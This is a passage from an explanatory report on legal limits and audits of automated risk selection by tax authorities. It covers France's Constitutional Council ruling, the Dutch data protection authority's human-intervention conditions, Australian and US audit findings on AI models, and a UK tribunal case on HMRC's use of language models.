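Because the lender is a public body, it would normally also have to give a statement of reasons that includes the legal ground for the refusal, such as a rule that borrowers must be able to repay. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.

### The French limit on self-revising algorithms

France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether bills comply with the constitution, had dealt with automated decisions by public authorities several years earlier. Its decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 concerned a bill that let the administration make decisions about individuals using only an algorithm. The bill's opponents argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation, and that a self-learning algorithm might change its own rules, so the administration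 would no longer know which rules had been applied.

The Council upheld the provision because the administration would still have to set the rules and criteria in advance. It also relied on several conditions:

- The decision must state that the administration used an algorithm, and the person can ask for its main characteristics.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which cannot rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the case. A judge can later demand details of the algorithm.
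- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health.

The administration must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an understandable form, how the algorithm was applied to their case. The Council concluded that a decision cannot be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the administration controls and validates the changes.

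The ruling does not ban machine learning. Suppose a tax office uses a model to impose late-filing penalties. If the model retrains itself every night and applies the new version in the morning, the office cannot use it as the sole basis for a penalty. If the model stays fixed until staff have tested and approved a new version, the office may be able to, provided it can explain each penalty in detail. Staff who approve a new version after glancing at one accuracy figure might claim to have validated it, but they would struggle to give that explanation. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, contained nearly the same wording about explanations. Its supporters wanted to stop the administration from using algorithms it no longer controlled and could not explain, citing deep learning as an example.

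French law is also stricter about secrets. Under the CJEU's approach, a regulator or judge weighs the secret against the person's right to know. The Constitutional Council held that if the administration cannot disclose how an algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it cannot base a decision on that algorithm alone. The administration therefore bears the consequences of the secrecy, and the person affected does not have to spend five years in litigation to get an explanation. This rule is reasonable for a public body, which can usually ask an official to decide.

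Since the SCHUFA ruling, an agency that has an official sign every result to avoid the French conditions risks breaching Article 22 if the signature makes no difference to the outcome.

### Audits, companies and tax secrecy

Public authorities often use scores in ways that may fall outside Article 22. A model that puts a taxpayer on a list for audit does not change what that person owes. But an audit can take weeks and cost the taxpayer accountants' fees, so a court might still find that selection has a significant effect, particularly if the authority withholds a refund until the audit ends. The case is much weaker for a letter asking for one missing receipt. The preamble's reference to monitoring tax evasion suggests that lawmakers expected Article 22 to cover at least some uses of scores by tax authorities.

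The GDPR also protects only human beings. If a supervisor's software wrongly grades a payment company as non-compliant, the company has no rights under Article 22, however closely the supervisor followed the grade. It would have to rely on administrative law and the supervisor's duty to give reasons. A sole trader whom the tax authority scores by name does have these rights. Much of financial supervisors' work therefore falls outside both CJEU rulings, while tax and benefit decisions about individuals are more likely to fall within them.

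Public authorities may also have a firmer legal basis for processing data than SCHUFA had. They usually process data to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, and in those cases the GDPR lets national lawmakers write more specific rules than they can for a private company pursuing its own interests. Those rules must still respect the regulation's basic principles, including fairness and accuracy.

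Lawmakers can also restrict the rights themselves under Article 23, in the GDPR's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, to protect important public interests such as taxation, monetary matters and social security, and for related inspection and regulatory work. A tax authority cannot restrict these rights simply by declaring its model confidential. It needs a law that is necessary and proportionate, respects the essence of the rights and, where relevant, sets out safeguards. People should normally be told about the restriction, unless that would defeat its purpose.

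For example, software might lead a tax authority to refuse a sole trader's VAT refund because several invoices from one supplier look false. If the authority revealed the invoice size that triggers a check, fraudsters could stay just below it. But the trader needs to know which invoices the authority doubts so that she can produce the delivery notes. A proportionate law could let the authority keep the threshold secret but require it to identify those invoices. The CJEU rejected Austria's general exclusion in a case about trade secrets, so it has not settled how far a tax law may restrict explanations. A law that denied every taxpayer any explanation would still be hard to defend as proportionate.

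Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendment would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states left the amendment out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They cannot begin negotiating with the European Parliament until it agrees its own position, which should happen in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing prohibition remains in force until the two sides agree on a new text.

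## The Dutch tax authority's attempt to prove meaningful human intervention

The Dutch tax authority uses more than 100 automated tools to sort tax returns and decide which ones officials should check. In March 2024, the lawyer who advises the Dutch state concluded that this kind of risk selection could well count as automated decision-making under Article 22, in which case the authority would need new legislation. The finance ministry asked for a second opinion from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority that had fined its minister over the childcare benefits affair.

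The AP was less restrictive than the state's lawyer, but it set conditions that the tax authority is still trying to show it meets. The AP has also supervised the tax authority more closely than usual since April 2024, under a five-year arrangement, according to an internal note in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

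### When risk selection needs no specific law

In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (October 2024), the AP interpreted "decision" broadly, so that software already makes a decision when it selects a return for checking or for automatic processing. The selection is also profiling if it rests on a general assumption about people. For example, a tool is profiling if it picks returns above a certain amount on the assumption that people with large amounts tend to make mistakes, but not if it picks them because a different legal rate starts at that amount.

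Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that don't rest on profiling. The AP found this law flawed because parliament had let each public body choose the safeguards that were supposed to bind it. General administrative law can often fill the gap, since it gives people a right to reasons and a way to object. Fully automated decisions that rest on profiling and have legal or similarly significant effects remain forbidden unless a specific law allows them.

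Risk selection on its own usually has neither, in the AP's view. Having to send in extra documents or wait longer for an assessment does not normally affect someone significantly. A public body can therefore select cases by risk without a specific law, provided that:

- it has investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it before using the tool
- it regularly checks whether the tool discriminates anyway
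- the selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention
- the selection does not automatically have other significant effects
- the person can find out about the selection.

Some lawyers disagree with this reading, and *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) summarises the debate. Zwenne, Van der Voorn and Zamani think the AP was undecided about whether selection is itself an Article 22 decision. They argue that the case law better supports treating selection as such a decision whenever it significantly affects the person. On that view, an official's careful check afterwards would not remedy a selection that had already done harm.

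### One tax return through the process

Suppose Noor buys her first home and deducts the financing costs on her income tax return. People often make mistakes the first time they deduct these costs, so one of the tax authority's rules flags first-time deductions.

Before anyone uses the rule, staff must show with validated research that first-time buyers make more mistakes, and that this justifies treating them differently. The AP would not allow a rule whose criteria nobody can examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because Noor might then have no effective way to argue in court that the rule discriminated against her.

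If no rule flags Noor's return, the software issues her assessment without any human involvement. The assessment has a legal effect, but the AP considers this lawful because the profiling only led to nobody looking at the return, while the amount of tax came from facts that Noor, her bank and her employer had supplied. This reasoning is a little generous, because if Noor forgot a deduction and nobody looks at her return, she loses money. The AP partly addresses this elsewhere in its advice, saying that automated systems should also look for signs that people have made mistakes to their own disadvantage.

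If the rule flags the return, an official checks it before the authority issues an assessment. The official must know how the selection process works and how it influences the final decision, and must at least check whether the assumption behind the rule holds for Noor. If the official lacks this knowledge, the AP does not consider the human intervention meaningful, even though an official has handled the file. The reviewers in the childcare benefits affair would have failed this requirement because they did not know why the model had picked a case.

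The official may ask Noor questions and go through the whole return. None of this normally affects her significantly. But if the software also stores a "risk" label beside her name, another tool could select her next year because of it. Noor could then face a full check every year, each of which could lead to new corrections, although no official had concluded that she was a risk. If the software sent the label to another agency, that agency might act on it too. The AP concluded that automatically storing or sharing a risk flag for other uses can easily be a significant effect in itself, because the flag can work against the person before any human has assessed it. This is forbidden without a specific law and safeguards.

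The authority should tell Noor why it selected her return no later than when she receives the assessment. It can be less specific if the details would help fraudsters, but it needs a proper legal basis for withholding them. Staff must also check periodically whether the rule selects some groups too often in practice.

### What the AP found in 2025

In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) asked the tax authority for details of every selection tool it used. The answers appear in the AP's *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). The oldest tool dated from 1994 or 1995. Developers had used machine learning to set the criteria or their weights in only a few tools.

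| Question | Tax authority's answer, as a share of its tools |
|---|---|
| How did staff arrive at the selection criteria? | General experience 40%, scientific or legal grounds almost 30%, statistical analysis under 10%, not recorded almost 15%, other just over 10% |
| Does a human intervene? | Yes for over 75%, no for almost 15%, unknown for the rest |
| Had staff assessed the privacy risks of the process? | Yes for under 10% |
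| Had staff assessed the effect on human rights? | None |
| Had staff tested the tool for bias? | A very small number |

The AP raised three concerns in its covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). For more than half of the tools, the tax authority could not show that the selection criteria were objectively justified, because they rested on general experience or nobody had documented their basis. The tax authority also did not seem to study regularly whether its tools discriminated. For some tools, human intervention was absent or unknown.

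These findings are mostly about missing evidence. The AP did not establish that any particular tool discriminated, and it relied on the tax authority's own answers, which were not always consistent. Some departments seem to have classified criteria chosen by a panel of experts as "general experience", while others classified them as "scientific or legal grounds". A tool without human intervention may also be lawful if its output has no significant effect. However, a tax authority that no longer knows why it adopted a rule will find it very hard to defend that rule against a claim of discrimination.

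State secretary Heijnen responded for the government in a September 2025 letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën, accepting the concerns and promising a plan by 1 December. The tax authority had already started measuring bias and was writing instructions for testing every selection rule. It would also enter all its high-impact algorithms in the public online Dutch algorithm register before the end of 2025. Heijnen warned that a specific law on risk selection would not be a complete solution, because the tools would still have to meet other legal requirements.

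### A working test of human intervention

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also explained in August 2025 how to tell whether human intervention is meaningful. A person's assessment has to determine the consequences instead of the computer's. For Noor's return, this means that:

- the official can see all the relevant information, including anything Noor adds, and can take her individual circumstances into account
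- the official has the training and competence to make the decision, and understands at least in outline why the tool selected the return and how a human assessment changes the outcome
- the official can go against the tool, does so when necessary and does not accept the reason for selection too readily.

Time pressure or a confusing computer system can undermine human intervention so much that the law still treats the decision as fully automated. A manager who gives officials three minutes for each return could therefore make the process unlawful without changing the software.

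The AP asked for less technical knowledge here than it had a year earlier. In 2024 it wrote that intervention was not meaningful if the official did not know the "precise" working of the rule or algorithm. A general understanding is more realistic for someone who handles returns from several tools, but it has to include why the particular return was flagged. Knowing that "the system looks at risk factors" would not help an official check Noor's deduction.

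The tax authority and the AP have not fully agreed on terms. The tax authority prefers the term "meaningful human contribution" for an official's involvement before a decision, to distinguish it from a person's right to have a human look again afterwards. Its plan defined meaningful intervention mainly as being able to judge whether the selection was right in a given case. The AP's *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten* objected to this definition, although its wording came almost directly from the AP's own 2024 advice. The objection is still a good one, because an official might see that the software was wrong to flag Noor's return but have no power to change what happens to it.

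Describing such a process is easier than showing that it works. The tax authority plans to examine human intervention as part of a data protection impact assessment, a structured study of the privacy risks in a process. This can reveal that officials lack training or cannot see the reason for a flag, but it is less likely to reveal that officials who have everything they need still approve the software's suggestions without checking them. Planting errors in test files would be a more direct way to detect this, but the plan does not mention it.

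### The case for selecting returns by computer

The AP itself accepts that the tax authority needs automated risk selection. The Netwerk van Publieke Dienstverleners (NPD), a network of about 80 Dutch public service bodies, goes further. Its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026) argues that public services cannot work effectively without these tools and that switching them off would put the services at risk.

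The benefit depends on how often each tool is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that businesses submit 10,000 claims for VAT refunds, 3% of the claims are wrong and officials have time to check 500. If officials choose at random, they will find about 15 wrong claims and delay about 485 correct ones. If a tool picks 500 claims of which 12% are wrong, they will find 60 wrong claims and delay 440 correct ones. With the tool, officials find four times as many wrong claims and delay about 45 fewer correct ones.

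The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects the tax authority to be able to show that its risk selection helps find more violations than random samples alone would. This is a sensible minimum, because a hit rate of 12% means little without a comparison to the rate from random checks. The tax authority cannot assume that its risk selection has this advantage. In Senegal, audits chosen by a risk score uncovered much less tax evasion than audits chosen by inspectors. Dutch staff had used statistical analysis to set the criteria for under 10% of their tools, so the evidence for most of the individual tools is considerably weaker than the general case for risk selection.

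### The plan to test 102 tools

The tax authority delivered its plan, *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), on the day it was due. The plan covers 102 tools but leaves out customs and the benefits agency, which is now separate from the tax authority. It also excludes correcting past decisions, so if staff find that a rule has wrongly selected people for years, they will have to handle those cases outside the project.

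Staff ranked the tools by how many returns they affect each year and by four warning signs: whether a tool uses sensitive or criminal data, whether it uses protected characteristics such as age or sex, whether it predates the GDPR, and whether a human intervenes.

| Priority | Tools |
|---|---|
| Very high | 4 |
| High | 9 |
| Medium | 40 |
| Low | 26 |
| Not yet ranked | 23 |

The results are a little surprising, because all four tools with very high priority deal with income tax and at least three of them have little to do with fraud detection. Those three select people to invite to file a return, to receive a shortened form or to alert to a possible refund. A model that looks for carousel fraud, in which traders reclaim VAT that nobody has paid, has only medium priority. This is because the ranking method counts how many returns a tool affects but ignores how much harm a wrong selection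 would do to one person, even though being suspected of fraud is presumably much worse than receiving the wrong form.

The ranking is also weak because it leaves out 23 tools, which staff could not rank without knowing how many returns each one affected. The top 13 are therefore the riskiest of only the 79 that were ranked. The tax authority has asked its departments to make their own, more thorough risk ranking.

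A team of seven tests each tool. The team includes a privacy lawyer, a data scientist, a tax specialist and the person responsible for the tool. They start with the individual rules, then examine the tool as a whole and the work process around it. They then check whether the tool selects any group too often, and compare what officials found in the returns it selected with what they found in returns chosen at random.

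For Noor's return, the team would ask why the rule singles out first-time buyers, how it interacts with the other rules, and what the official sees and can change. It would then look at who else the rule selects and how many of those returns contain mistakes.

The tax authority estimated that each tool in the first phase would require 264 working days of staff time, almost half for the data protection impact assessment. It expects later tests to be much more efficient, but still budgeted about 21,750 working days for 2026 and 2027 together. That figure includes only a small reserve for fixing problems and excludes any larger changes to the tools.

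### The AP's assessment and the December deadline

The AP assessed the plan in a letter to the ministry dated 23 February 2026, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). It called the plan a solid basis for improvement but wrote that success would depend on how the tax authority carried it out. Delays, including in changing the tools, could lead to heavier enforcement.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) also wanted more detail, noting in its annex that it was not always clear why a tool had a certain priority. The tax authority replied that it still had to work this out internally and that the list it had sent was already out of date. It also still had to recruit some of the staff. The AP asked for monthly reports on the tools tested and said it would do its own follow-up checks.

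The tax authority aims to finish testing 40 of the 102 tools by 31 December 2026, including the 13 with high or very high priority. Meeting this target would leave 62 tools untested. The 13 priority tools would not necessarily be lawful by then either, because the authority plans to fix any faults after testing, and a tool that failed its test in December could still be selecting returns in January.

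The authority spent much of early 2026 on preparations. It expected to finish its common standard for the tests by 1 February, but not the instructions for applying it until May. It also planned to complete an updated inventory of its tools around the end of 2026, so the list could grow as the deadline arrives. The interior ministry's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), the government's 12 June letter to parliament on risk selection, mentioned the AP's continuing supervision of the tax authority but did not report how many tools had been tested. With less than four weeks left, the published plans and assessments are evidence of a serious effort to prove meaningful human intervention, but they do not yet prove it.

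### Testing for discrimination without sensitive data

To find out whether a tool selects one group too often, staff need to know who belongs to that group. This is fairly easy for age, because the tax authority knows people's dates of birth. It is much harder for ethnic origin, which people do not state on their tax returns. The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies. This helps protect people from misuse of data about their ethnic origin, but it can also prevent the tax authority from detecting its own discrimination.

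Public statistics can help a little. Suppose a tool flags 6% of returns in a neighbourhood where half the residents have a migration background, and 3% in one where a tenth do. The tool might be discriminating, or the first neighbourhood might have more self-employed people, whose returns are more complicated. To find out which, staff would need to compare self-employed people with and without a migration background, which they cannot do with neighbourhood averages.

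A random sample of returns does not solve this problem either. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, staff would still need to know the ethnicity of each person in the sample. A statistics office could link the data and give the tax authority only group totals. It would still need a legal basis for linking the data, and the totals for small groups might be too imprecise to use.

The tax authority listed this problem among the risks in *PID Selectie-instrumenten*. The law might not allow it to use the data, or the data might not exist. It planned to use public sources such as the national statistics office where possible, and to follow the position of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) once that was known. The AP had expected to give its advice in the last quarter of 2025, but then promised in its supervision plan, *Toezicht AP* (2026), to give guidance at some point in 2026. In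 June 2026 the Ministerie van BZK was still exploring when public bodies may use sensitive data to test for bias. The tax authority therefore had to start testing before it knew which data it could use.

### Other public bodies and what they tell people

Other Dutch public bodies have these problems too. Drouen and colleagues asked 86 public service bodies whether they used automated risk selection and received 50 answers. Of these, 22% said yes, 68% said no and 10% did not know. The researchers also interviewed staff at 11 bodies, many of which were still working out which tools they had. Most of the tools were simple decision trees. The researchers call their findings indicative because so few bodies responded.

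The Ministerie van BZK drew a more confident conclusion from the study, writing that meaningful human intervention always took place between a risk selection and any decision. But the study relied on what the bodies told the researchers and did not examine how officials worked. Many of the bodies said that the selection did not influence the official, who treated a selected file like any other. This is not enough to meet the AP's standard, because an official who ignores the selection may also not know the reason for it, and then cannot check whether the assumption behind it was right.

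Selection may also influence officials more than these bodies think. One interviewee said that when a risk profile is very good at finding offenders, staff see only offenders and start to believe that people in general tend to break the rules. Adding random files to the workload reminds them that most people follow the rules. It also provides the baseline that the AP wants, although officials then spend time on files that are probably fine.

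None of the bodies interviewed told people in a decision that risk selection had played a part, although some were working on it. The NPD notes that bodies could do this in many ways, from referring to a general privacy statement to explaining in detail how the tool affected a particular decision. Detailed explanations could be a lot of work for a body that sends millions of letters. Staff within the tax authority have asked whether a privacy statement and an entry in the algorithm register are together enough. The AP planned to investigate in the second half of 2026 how the authority informs people.

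The register is useful to journalists and researchers who want to know which tools the government uses, but much less useful to Noor. She could read the entry for the income tax tool and still not know that it had selected her return, or that it did so because of her first-time deduction.

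## Auditors and a tribunal examine AI in tax authorities

The Dutch data protection authority relied heavily on the tax authority's own account of its tools. National auditors can usually demand the underlying records, and in Australia and the United States they have done so for AI in tax administration. In the United Kingdom, a tax adviser without that power had to go to a tribunal to get an order requiring HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) to say whether it held the records he wanted.

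### Australia's first AI audit

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audits government bodies on behalf of parliament. It chose the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) for its first audit of how an agency governs AI, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). The auditors examined the ATO's general arrangements for governing AI from July 2022 to June 2024. They also examined 14 models the ATO put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and a separate group of models for assessing claims for work-related expenses.

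Most of these models look for signs that a tax return is wrong. One estimates how likely a small business is to have left out income, and several compare a tax agent's clients with those of other agents. In May 2024, the ATO was using 43 AI models it had built. It told the auditors that none made fully automated decisions, but 13 could trigger an action without a person. Eleven sent "nudge" messages and seven selected cases for compliance checks. Other automated actions included blocking online self-service, so the taxpayer had to phone.

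The ANAO concluded that the ATO's arrangements for adopting AI were "partly effective", but found that the ATO lacked effective arrangements for designing, developing, deploying and monitoring AI models.

| What the auditors looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| A completed data ethics assessment | Missing for 32 of 43 models (74%) |
| Evidence that developers had assessed bias and fairness | Missing for all 14 recent models |
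| Evidence of ongoing performance monitoring | Missing for all 14 |
| Technical performance measures | Developed for 1 of 14 |
| Training materials for the staff using the model | Developed for 1 of 14 |

The 74% figure covers all 43 models, but the ATO required an assessment only for those that were new or had changed significantly since January 2022. By the ATO's count, 24 models fell under this rule, and 14 of those (58%) had no assessment. The auditors questioned that count, which included only two of the 21 older models even though the ATO's guidance treated any update to a model or its data as a significant change. Of the 11 models that had an assessment, ten shared a single screening exercise, after which staff decided that a full assessment was unnecessary.

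The auditors did not find that any of the models had treated taxpayers unfairly. The 14 recent models were also less than a year old. The ATO said ten of them were hard to measure because they look for patterns in data without known right answers. The ATO could still have recorded what officials found when they checked the people these models flagged.

### Records that the auditors could not rely on

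The ATO's records were so poor that the ANAO extracted officials' mailboxes to find out what had happened. For the 14 recent models, staff had signed checklists confirming that colleagues had "reviewed and accepted" all 33 design documents, although 15 of them were still unfinished. The auditors also found that some staff had reviewed their own changes to a model's code.

The ATO's ethics team twice asked its data scientists about progress in assessing the work-related expenses models and got no reply, although both teams worked in the same division. The ATO began using the first of the newer expenses models in August 2021 but did not complete the ethics assessment until December 2024, when the audit was almost over. Its internal auditors had reported gaps in AI governance in 2022, but the ATO could no longer find their advice.

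The ATO also had no complete list of its AI. In September 2024 it assured the auditors that they knew about every use. The next month it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. It had since retired the original models but still used commercial software with AI to analyse large collections of data.

The ATO does not count rules-based software as AI, so even a complete list of its AI might leave out some of the software that matters most to taxpayers. A program that averaged people's incomes, as Robodebt did, could be missing. An inventory is more useful to an auditor if it covers every automated tool that can affect someone's tax or benefits.

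### A strike rate of 99.6%

The ATO could show that officials nearly always found something wrong in the expenses claims its models selected. In July 2024 it reported "strike rates" (the share of closed cases in which officials adjusted at least one claim) of 97.86% and 99.60% for two of these models.

These figures are hard to interpret, though they look excellent. A correction of a few dollars counts as a strike, and so would a valid claim denied because the taxpayer did not send a receipt. As with the Dutch selection tools, the figures also mean little without the strike rate for randomly chosen claims as a comparison.

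The ATO had some evidence that its newer method was better. In tests on data from 2015 to 2020, the newer method improved the selection of cases with real errors by 19 percentage points over the previous one. But once the models were in use, the ATO left such comparisons out of its regular reports. It also could not tell from the strike rate how carefully officials had checked the claims.

The ANAO wrote that it was still building the skills to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice, so this audit mainly covered governance. The audit cost about A$893,000, and some of that money presumably went to reconstructing events that the ATO should have recorded.

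### What the Australian Taxation Office did next

The ANAO made seven recommendations, and the ATO (2025) accepted all of them on the day the report came out. Among other things, it agreed to define who is responsible for each model, complete the missing ethics assessments, set rules for testing and approval, and keep better records.

Progress since then has been uneven. The ATO first planned to finish an AI policy in 2024, then moved the date to December 2025. In its transparency statement of February 2026, it said it would release a standalone policy "soon". In his April *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*, the ATO's chief data officer, Andrew Watson (2026), described the policy's main rules. Staff may use only approved tools for approved purposes, a person must oversee the AI, and staff must manage AI-generated records properly. He also said the ATO should not deploy anything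 it cannot explain, defend or audit. Several of the models the auditors examined in 2024 would have had difficulty meeting this standard.

One AI use in the transparency statement is better designed than the Dutch benefits model. The ATO scores online identity accounts for signs of theft, and its investigators see the score and the factors behind it before deciding whether to suspend an account. They can also look at low-scoring accounts. The ATO gave no figures for how often investigators disagree with the score, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review adds.

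The ATO's executive has prioritised seven new uses of AI. Some would gather the facts of a case and match them to the law, or draft papers setting out the ATO's position. Another would write missing documentation for old computer code and suggest what its programmers intended. This could help the staff who maintain the code, but a plausible explanation written years later is not evidence of why someone chose a rule.

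Neither the statement nor Watson's speech shows how many of the seven recommendations the ATO has completed. The ATO's system for monitoring all its models is due by December 2026. The ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a further examination of the ATO as a possibility, but the auditors have not committed to it.

### Why missing documentation matters in American research audits

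The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, audits a sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. It has been testing AI to choose the sample. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS had not finished documenting how the models worked. The missing details included which models the developers had considered, how they had set the risk levels and how they had divided the data.

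This may sound like a minor problem with paperwork, but an estimate from a sample can be badly wrong if nobody knows how staff chose the sample. Suppose, with invented figures and a simpler method than the real one, that a tenth of all returns are high-risk and 40% of those contain errors. Only 5% of the remaining returns do. The share of all returns with errors is then:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

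If the AI fills half the sample with high-risk returns, auditors will find errors in 22.5% of the sample. Analysts can still work out the correct figure of 8.5%, but only if they know each return's risk group and the size of each group. If someone moved the boundary between the groups halfway through the year without recording it, the estimate would be wrong and perhaps nobody would notice. The estimate matters because the sums are large. The IRS put the gap between tax owed and tax paid on time at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

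The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations. By August 2025 it had documented how it chose the models, how to run them and when to update them, but it had not finished documenting how to check that an updated model still works. IRS officials said in May 2025 that this work was on hold because of competing priorities.

Audit results are an incomplete check on a selection model because examiners miss errors. The IRS adjusts for these missed errors when it estimates the income that individuals fail to report, which raises the resulting tax gap from $145 billion to $278 billion. GAO found that the IRS had not analysed why so much goes undetected. A model that learns from examiners' results can repeat their mistakes, as the Dutch benefits model repeated those of its reviewers.

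The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, has nevertheless urged the agency to make more use of these results. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) also called for better ways to evaluate the models' performance. This advice is sensible, provided the IRS also audits some returns at random.

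### A growing inventory and a shrinking staff

AI use at the IRS has grown quickly. TIGTA reported 30 active AI projects in February 2024, with another 38 planned. By June 2025 the IRS's internal list had 126 active uses, 77 still in development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Some of this growth came from finding AI that the IRS already had. The IRS had begun 43 of the uses before it published its first list in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. One tool, which looks for IRS system users who might be a security threat, took more than two and a half years to appear in the inventory. Definitions also changed. In 2023, federal guidance told agencies to list every regression model, but in 2024 it did not, so a simple model could drop off the list even if the model itself had not changed.

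GAO also found AI tools that were missing from the list. IRS officials said contractors were supplying several of these to help build criminal cases, which is among the most serious uses a tax authority can have because the people affected could go to prison. For more than a quarter of the listed uses, the IRS had not recorded how it expected to benefit from the tool, which makes it hard for an auditor to judge whether the tool is working.

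During the staff cuts of 2025, the IRS lost many of the people who could have answered such questions. Its research and analytics unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The Washington Times (2026), citing GAO's findings, reported that the office that handles AI contracts lost 40% of its staff and that the chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left. The IRS still plans to use more AI, but it had not identified which skills it was missing.

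These losses make good records more important. When a model's developer leaves, colleagues can rerun the code but may not know why it gives one fact twice as much weight as another. GAO also found that several IRS bodies oversaw individual AI uses, but none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. TIGTA recommended in November 2024 that the IRS speed up its new governance arrangements, and the federal list of oversight recommendations shows this recommendation as open.

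The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include checking the quality of the inventory and preparing a plan for AI staffing. But GAO's audit took almost two years, and its report described the inventory as it stood nine months before publication. An agency that adds dozens of AI uses a year needs its own continuous checks between audits.

US watchdogs have also begun to look at automated tools that communicate with taxpayers. In June 2026 TIGTA said that the IRS should develop a way to measure the accuracy of its chat applications for collecting tax (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*). A taxpayer could incur a penalty if a chatbot gives the wrong payment deadline. AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own, would be harder to audit because the final answer may not show which files the agent opened or what it changed. The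 ATO is only starting to plan how it will use agents.

### Thomas Elsbury's question to HMRC

British companies can claim tax relief for research and development (R&D). HMRC may pay the relief in cash, which attracts fraudsters. Thomas Elsbury runs a business that advises companies on these claims. Some of his contacts showed him letters from HMRC that had American spellings, em dashes, and convincing statements that did not fit the facts of the claim. In December 2023 he asked HMRC, under freedom of information law, how its R&D compliance team was using language models, how it protected companies' confidential research, and what its rules on human oversight were.

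HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because releasing it could harm tax collection. It repeated this answer after an internal review. In September 2024 it told the Information Commissioner, who handles complaints about such refusals, that the answer had been a mistake and that it now wanted to "neither confirm nor deny" that it held any information.

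A refusal of this kind makes sense when the existence of information is itself sensitive. If a gang leader asks whether the police have a file on an informant in the gang, either answer could put someone in danger, so the police have to give the same reply whether or not the file exists. HMRC argued that uncertainty about its use of AI would deter fraudsters, and the Commissioner agreed in November 2024. But HMRC had already told Elsbury twice that the information existed.

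Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and won in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). To justify its refusal, HMRC had to show that answering yes or no would cause real harm to tax collection, or would be likely to, and that the public interest in avoiding that harm outweighed the public interest in an answer. The tribunal found that HMRC had asserted the harm but provided no evidence of it. It compared the change of position to trying to force a genie back into its bottle.

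The tribunal also thought that HMRC's refusal strengthened the suspicion that officials were using AI, perhaps without permission, and that this could put honest companies off claiming. Elsbury said that some small firms had repaid between £5,000 and £10,000 of relief because they did not want the stress and legal costs of arguing with HMRC. If that is common, the secrecy undermines a relief that is meant to encourage research.

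The evidence for this effect was fairly weak. Claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 a year to 66,000 in 2022–23, and the tribunal found it plausible that this was as much because honest claimants were discouraged as because fraudsters were deterred. But it had no figures to separate the two groups. Elsbury also said that HMRC was now challenging about 20% of claims, up from 2–5%, which could have put companies off even if people had written every letter.

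The tribunal's reasoning about fraud was stronger. A criminal who learns that officials use a language model to draft letters still does not know which claims they check or what makes them suspicious.

### What the tribunal did and did not make public

The tribunal ordered HMRC to tell Elsbury, for each part of the request, whether it had held the information. HMRC then had to supply any information it had held or explain its grounds for refusing. It had 35 working days from the decision to comply, unless there was an appeal.

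The First-tier Tribunal found only that letters from HMRC indicated some use of AI. Some accounts of the case go further. Shirley (2025), in *AI in HMRC*, wrote that the tribunal had revealed that HMRC was using AI to assess and reject claims. Nobody had challenged Elsbury's evidence, because the Commissioner did not attend the hearing and HMRC was not a party to the case. American spellings can come from a word processor's settings, and a letter that does not fit the facts can come from a template or an overworked official. The decision does not establish which tool HMRC used, if any, or whether it affected the outcome of a claim.

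Other requests may still fail. Elsbury's case involved an exemption that requires a tribunal to weigh the public interest, but a separate law generally prohibits HMRC from disclosing the information it holds. In *Gordon v (1) Information Commissioner and (2) HM Revenue & Customs* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that this prohibition covers more than taxpayers' confidential information. Where the related absolute exemption applies, HMRC does not have to show that secrecy serves the public interest.

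### The evidence an auditor needs

The findings from the three countries suggest six kinds of evidence that an institution should have ready before an auditor arrives.

| Evidence | What it should contain | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every automated tool that can affect a case, including bought and rules-based software | ANAO and GAO both found uses missing from the lists they received |
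| Named owner | The person who can change or stop the tool and must answer for it | ANAO found that responsibilities for models were not always clear |
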